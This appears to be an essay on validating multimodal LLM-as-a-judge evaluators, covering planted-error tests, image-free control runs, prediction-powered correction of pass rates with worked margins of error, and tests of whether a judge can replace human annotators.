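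A judge needs a separate test for each thing it grades. *UniWeaver* already gives its judges different instructions for text and for visuals, and a validation study should keep the two sets of results separate too. In such a study, people check the claims in the text against all the sources, including the pictures. They grade how well each image fits the surrounding text and how useful it is there. They then read the whole answer as a user would, looking for repeated pictures, missing steps and diagrams in the wrong order.

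One overall score can hide large differences in how well a model judges different features. Calderon and colleagues compared models with people who rated five features of skin lesions in photographs. Every model tested was an acceptable substitute for an annotator on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border. A judge of paper aeroplane diagrams could similarly be good at recognising the paper but bad at seeing where its corners meet.

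### Planting errors

A random sample of real answers often contains too few bad ones to measure reliably what share the judge catches. If 10% of 150 answers are bad, a detection rate of 80% is based on only 15 answers and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Researchers can create more bad answers by inserting one known error into each of a set of good ones.

| Planted error | Example | What should happen to the scores |
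|---|---|---|
| Swapped picture | The wing diagram appears beside the corner fold | The image's score for fit falls |
| Contradicting label | The diagram gives 3 cm where the text gives 2 cm | The image's score for fit falls |
| Missing step | The corner fold and its diagram are gone | The score for the whole answer falls |
| Decorative image | A photo of the finished aeroplane replaces a diagram | The score for helpfulness falls |

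Each kind of error needs its own detection rate, because a judge may catch nearly all the swapped pictures and none of the decorative ones. If the judge catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Dividing the 100 errors among the four kinds would leave 25 of each and widen the margin for each rate to about 16 points. Reducing the margin to 4 points for one kind would require 400 errors of that kind.

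Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They started with good answers about images and good images made from written prompts, then had models introduce more than 4,000 errors of 40 kinds. People compared each altered version with the original and labeled the change "valid" if it was subtle but deserved a lower score, "invalid" if it was too obvious or made no sense, and "score-invariant" if it didn't deserve a lower score, as with a paraphrase.

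The answers with harmless changes help identify a judge that has a high detection rate because it marks down anything unfamiliar. In the paper aeroplane example, researchers could reword a step or substitute an equally clear diagram. If the judge marks down 80% of the answers with errors and 30% of those with harmless changes, the 80% detection rate greatly overstates its usefulness.

Khan and colleagues tested four leading models from early 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In some conditions, the judges missed more than half the errors. They caught more when they compared the altered version with the original than when they scored it alone. A study should therefore test the judge the way it will be used, since a developer who scores single answers has no perfect version to compare them with. The judges also sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the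 score, so researchers should count an error as caught only if the score falls.

A test that adds an error to a picture or its description should leave the rest of the answer intact. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges reliably rejected visually wrong answers only when the written reasoning was damaged too. To avoid revealing the error, *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* has a model change one small visual detail in the reasoning and keep the final answer the same.

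Planted errors show which mistakes a judge can catch, but not how often those mistakes occur. They cover only the errors the researchers thought of. So the study still needs the random sample of real answers.

### Hiding the picture from the judge

The same test should include a run in which the judge is given only the text. Without the images, it has no legitimate way to detect a swapped picture. If it still flags 30 of 100 swaps, either the text reveals some of them or the judge is marking answers down for another reason. If the judge flags 80 when it also has the images, at least 50 of those detections depended on the pictures, apart from random variation between runs. This control doesn't apply to a missing step, which a careful reader can often notice from the text alone.

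A more demanding test edits the picture so that a false statement becomes true and checks whether the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, define a score for this:

grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

A judge can get a grounding score of 0 because it ignores the picture, or because the edit is hard to make out, even if it reads the original picture well. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also used the unedited picture to measure how often each judge preferred correct reasoning to a version with a planted visual error. Llama 3.2 Vision preferred the correct reasoning on all 22 science questions, although its grounding score was 0. Someone who looked only at that score would have rejected it for ignoring pictures, which it could apparently read.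 With so few questions, its true detection rate could be as low as about 85%.

The pattern was similar in a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 0.87 for detection and 0.70 for grounding. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that researchers shouldn't report a grounding score without a detection rate. To some extent, a detection rate shouldn't be reported alone either, because it means little if the wrong version simply sounds less plausible, which the run without pictures checks for.

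A software fault can also keep images from reaching the judge. According to Strands Agents' *Multimodal Output Evaluator*, the documentation for a testing tool, the judge receives an ordinary text prompt whenever the input contains no images. This is convenient for test sets that mix questions with and without images, but if a faulty pipeline drops the images, the judge will still return scores. Researchers should therefore check that the judge received the images.

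### Correcting an average with human labels

A judge doesn't have to be unbiased for its average to be useful, as long as researchers can estimate the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a few human labels, a method that ARES brought to retrieval-augmented generation. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is off. For pass-or-fail grades:

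corrected rate = judge's pass rate − (wrong passes − wrong fails) / labelled answers

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 2,000 answers. People label another 150 answers from the same systems and questions. The judge wrongly passes 18 of these and wrongly fails 3, so it overstates the pass rate by 15/150, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting this gives a corrected rate of 72%.

The margin of error has two sources, the small labelled sample and the larger set that only the judge graded:

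margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / labelled answers + variance of the judge's grades / other answers)

If each wrong pass counts as 1, each wrong fail as −1 and each correct grade as 0, the errors average 0.1 and their variance is 21/150 − 0.1², or 0.13. The variance of the grades is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.13/150 + 0.148/2,000), or about 0.06, so the corrected rate is 72%, plus or minus about 6 points.

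Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 150 human labels. If the judge graded 20,000 answers instead of 2,000, the margin would shrink only from 6.0 to 5.8 points. With the 150 human labels alone, the margin would be about 7 points. Adding the judge's 2,000 grades therefore reduces the margin about as much as adding roughly 64 human labels would, which helps but does not replace human labeling.

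If the judge also passed 82% of the labelled answers, it agreed with people on 86% of them and its kappa was about 0.61. The uncorrected pass rate was still 10 points too high, even though many researchers would call that kappa substantial agreement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* therefore recommends correcting the pass rate however good the agreement looks.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) refines the method by adjusting how much weight the judge's grades get. If the judge is useless, its grades get a weight near zero, and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, the best weight would reduce the margin slightly, to about 5.7 points.

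An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, uses the share of good answers that the judge passes and the share of bad answers that it fails:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + share of bad answers failed − 1) / (share of good answers passed + share of bad answers failed − 1)

This estimator also gives 72% in the example, but its margin of about 9 points is wider than the margin from the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this estimator in large samples.

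### When the correction fails

The labelled answers have to resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose the annotators label only answers without pictures, because these are quicker to check, and the judge overstates the pass rate of such answers by 2 points. The corrected rate would then be 80% when the true rate is 72%. The margin of error would still be small, because it does not account for this bias.

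Developers can cause a similar error by adjusting the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the labels. The judge then makes fewer mistakes on the labelled answers than on new ones, so the correction is too small. Developers should tune the prompt on a separate set of labelled answers, even if they only read a few disagreements and reword the instructions.

Reusing a judge's error rates from one system in a Rogan–Gladen correction for another saves labelling, but the correction may also be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on two models' answers to biology questions. It scored the judge by adding the share of right answers passed to the share of wrong answers failed, then subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one comparison,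 reusing the error rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

The risk seems greater with mixed answers, because one system might make mostly factual mistakes and another might mostly misplace pictures. Each system needs its own labelled sample, at least until researchers show that the judge treats them alike.

The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't remove mistakes that the annotators share. It also corrects only the average, so it can't be used to filter answers. In the example, the judge wrongly passes about 240 of the 2,000 answers, but the correction doesn't identify which ones. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts individual verdicts for groups in which a judge is overconfident, such as answers from its own model family. It reports that this better predicts which answer people prefer, but a judge that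 misread a diagram would still need to process it again.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues checks whether a model judge could replace one of the human annotators. It compares the judge with each annotator in turn. On each item, whichever of the two more closely matches the remaining annotators gets the credit, and both get it if they tie. The judge beats the annotator only if its share of credited items is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for cost, which is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. To pass, the judge has to beat at least half of the annotators after an adjustment for the number of comparisons.

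Suppose three trained annotators and a judge grade 100 images. The judge's grade is closer to the other two annotators' grades on 15 images, the first annotator's is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 80% and the first annotator 85%. The 5-point gap is within the allowance of 15, but 100 images aren't enough to rule out a gap larger than that. If the pattern is the same for all three annotators, the judge fails the test with 100 images and passes with 200.

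This test works best when the same few people grade every item, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the original test, developed a version for items graded by different people. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human grades each, replaces one of the three with the judge's grade and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if alpha doesn't fall by more than:

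allowed drop = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If people's alpha is 0.6, the allowed drop is 0.04. In 95% of the random draws, the drop must stay within the limit calculated for that draw. In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate judges.

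Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. None passed on Flickr8k-Expert, in which experts rate how well captions describe photographs. The human raters' alpha was 0.87, so the allowed drop was only about 0.013. The best judge lowered alpha to 0.85, slightly more than allowed.

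The Statistical Turing Test, by He and colleagues, is stricter in another way. It tests whether a panel that includes the model is equivalent to an all-human panel, so a judge can fail because it makes the panel agree too well. That makes more sense when researchers want to preserve the variety of human opinion than when they want the most accurate grade.

A judge that passes any of these tests is about as good as one more annotator from the same group, which means little if the annotators barely agree. Passing also doesn't show that the judge used the image or that it ranks systems correctly, so these tests can't replace checks with planted errors or a comparison across systems.

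### When the judge or the prompt changes

A validation result applies only to the model and prompt tested. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate summaries, it beat none of the annotators. With four examples in the prompt, it beat 77% of them on average. In the larger study by Omar and colleagues, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95 when each judge was given its best prompt. Some of that rise may be luck, since the best of several attempts on the same data tends to look better than it is.

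*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) notes that published conclusions about whether judges can replace human annotators cover one input and one configuration. It added irrelevant pictures to a text task and found that they made judges less stable. A judge validated on answers with one picture might therefore need another test before it grades answers with six.

Repeating the test takes fairly little work if only the judge has changed, because the human grades and planted errors remain valid. Researchers can run the new judge on the same answers and compare the results. They should keep some graded answers out of tuning and use them only for this test, or repeated tuning will gradually fit the judge to the test answers. If the systems being graded have changed, people need to grade new answers.

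### Cost and the division of labour

If checking a mixed answer against its sources takes ten minutes, three people would need a combined 75 hours to each grade the same 150 answers. At the prices Ma and colleagues report for M²RAG, a judge could grade the text and images of 2,000 answers with five pictures each for about $170. In the example above, those grades were as useful as about 64 more human labels, which would take three people a combined 32 hours.

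The more closely the judge's grades track human grades, the fewer human labels are needed. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, with 1,000 answers, a judge whose squared correlation with human grades is 0.4 makes each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge. This rises to about 2.3 labels at 0.6, and there is almost no benefit at 0.2 or below. For a small evaluation with a weak judge, it may be simpler to have people grade everything.

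People are also needed to decide what counts as a good answer. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues against having them merely approve a model's verdicts, because people under time pressure tend to accept what they see. At TREC, assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels before judging agreed with it more often. But giving a long answer a single score without help is tiring and produces inconsistent grades.

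Dietz suggests that people list what an answer must have, should have or must avoid, and that a model then check every answer for those items. They first read anonymous answers in random order and mark what matters. The model can tidy their wording and show which answers each item would match, but it can't add items. Dietz presents a prototype for text rather than an experiment, although the TREC results with human-edited lists give the idea some support.

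The same approach could work for answers with pictures. For an answer on how to fold a paper aeroplane, an expert might require a diagram of the corners meeting at the centre line and rule out pictures of any other design. The model would still have to recognise the right diagram in each answer, and swapping in a wrong one would test whether it can.
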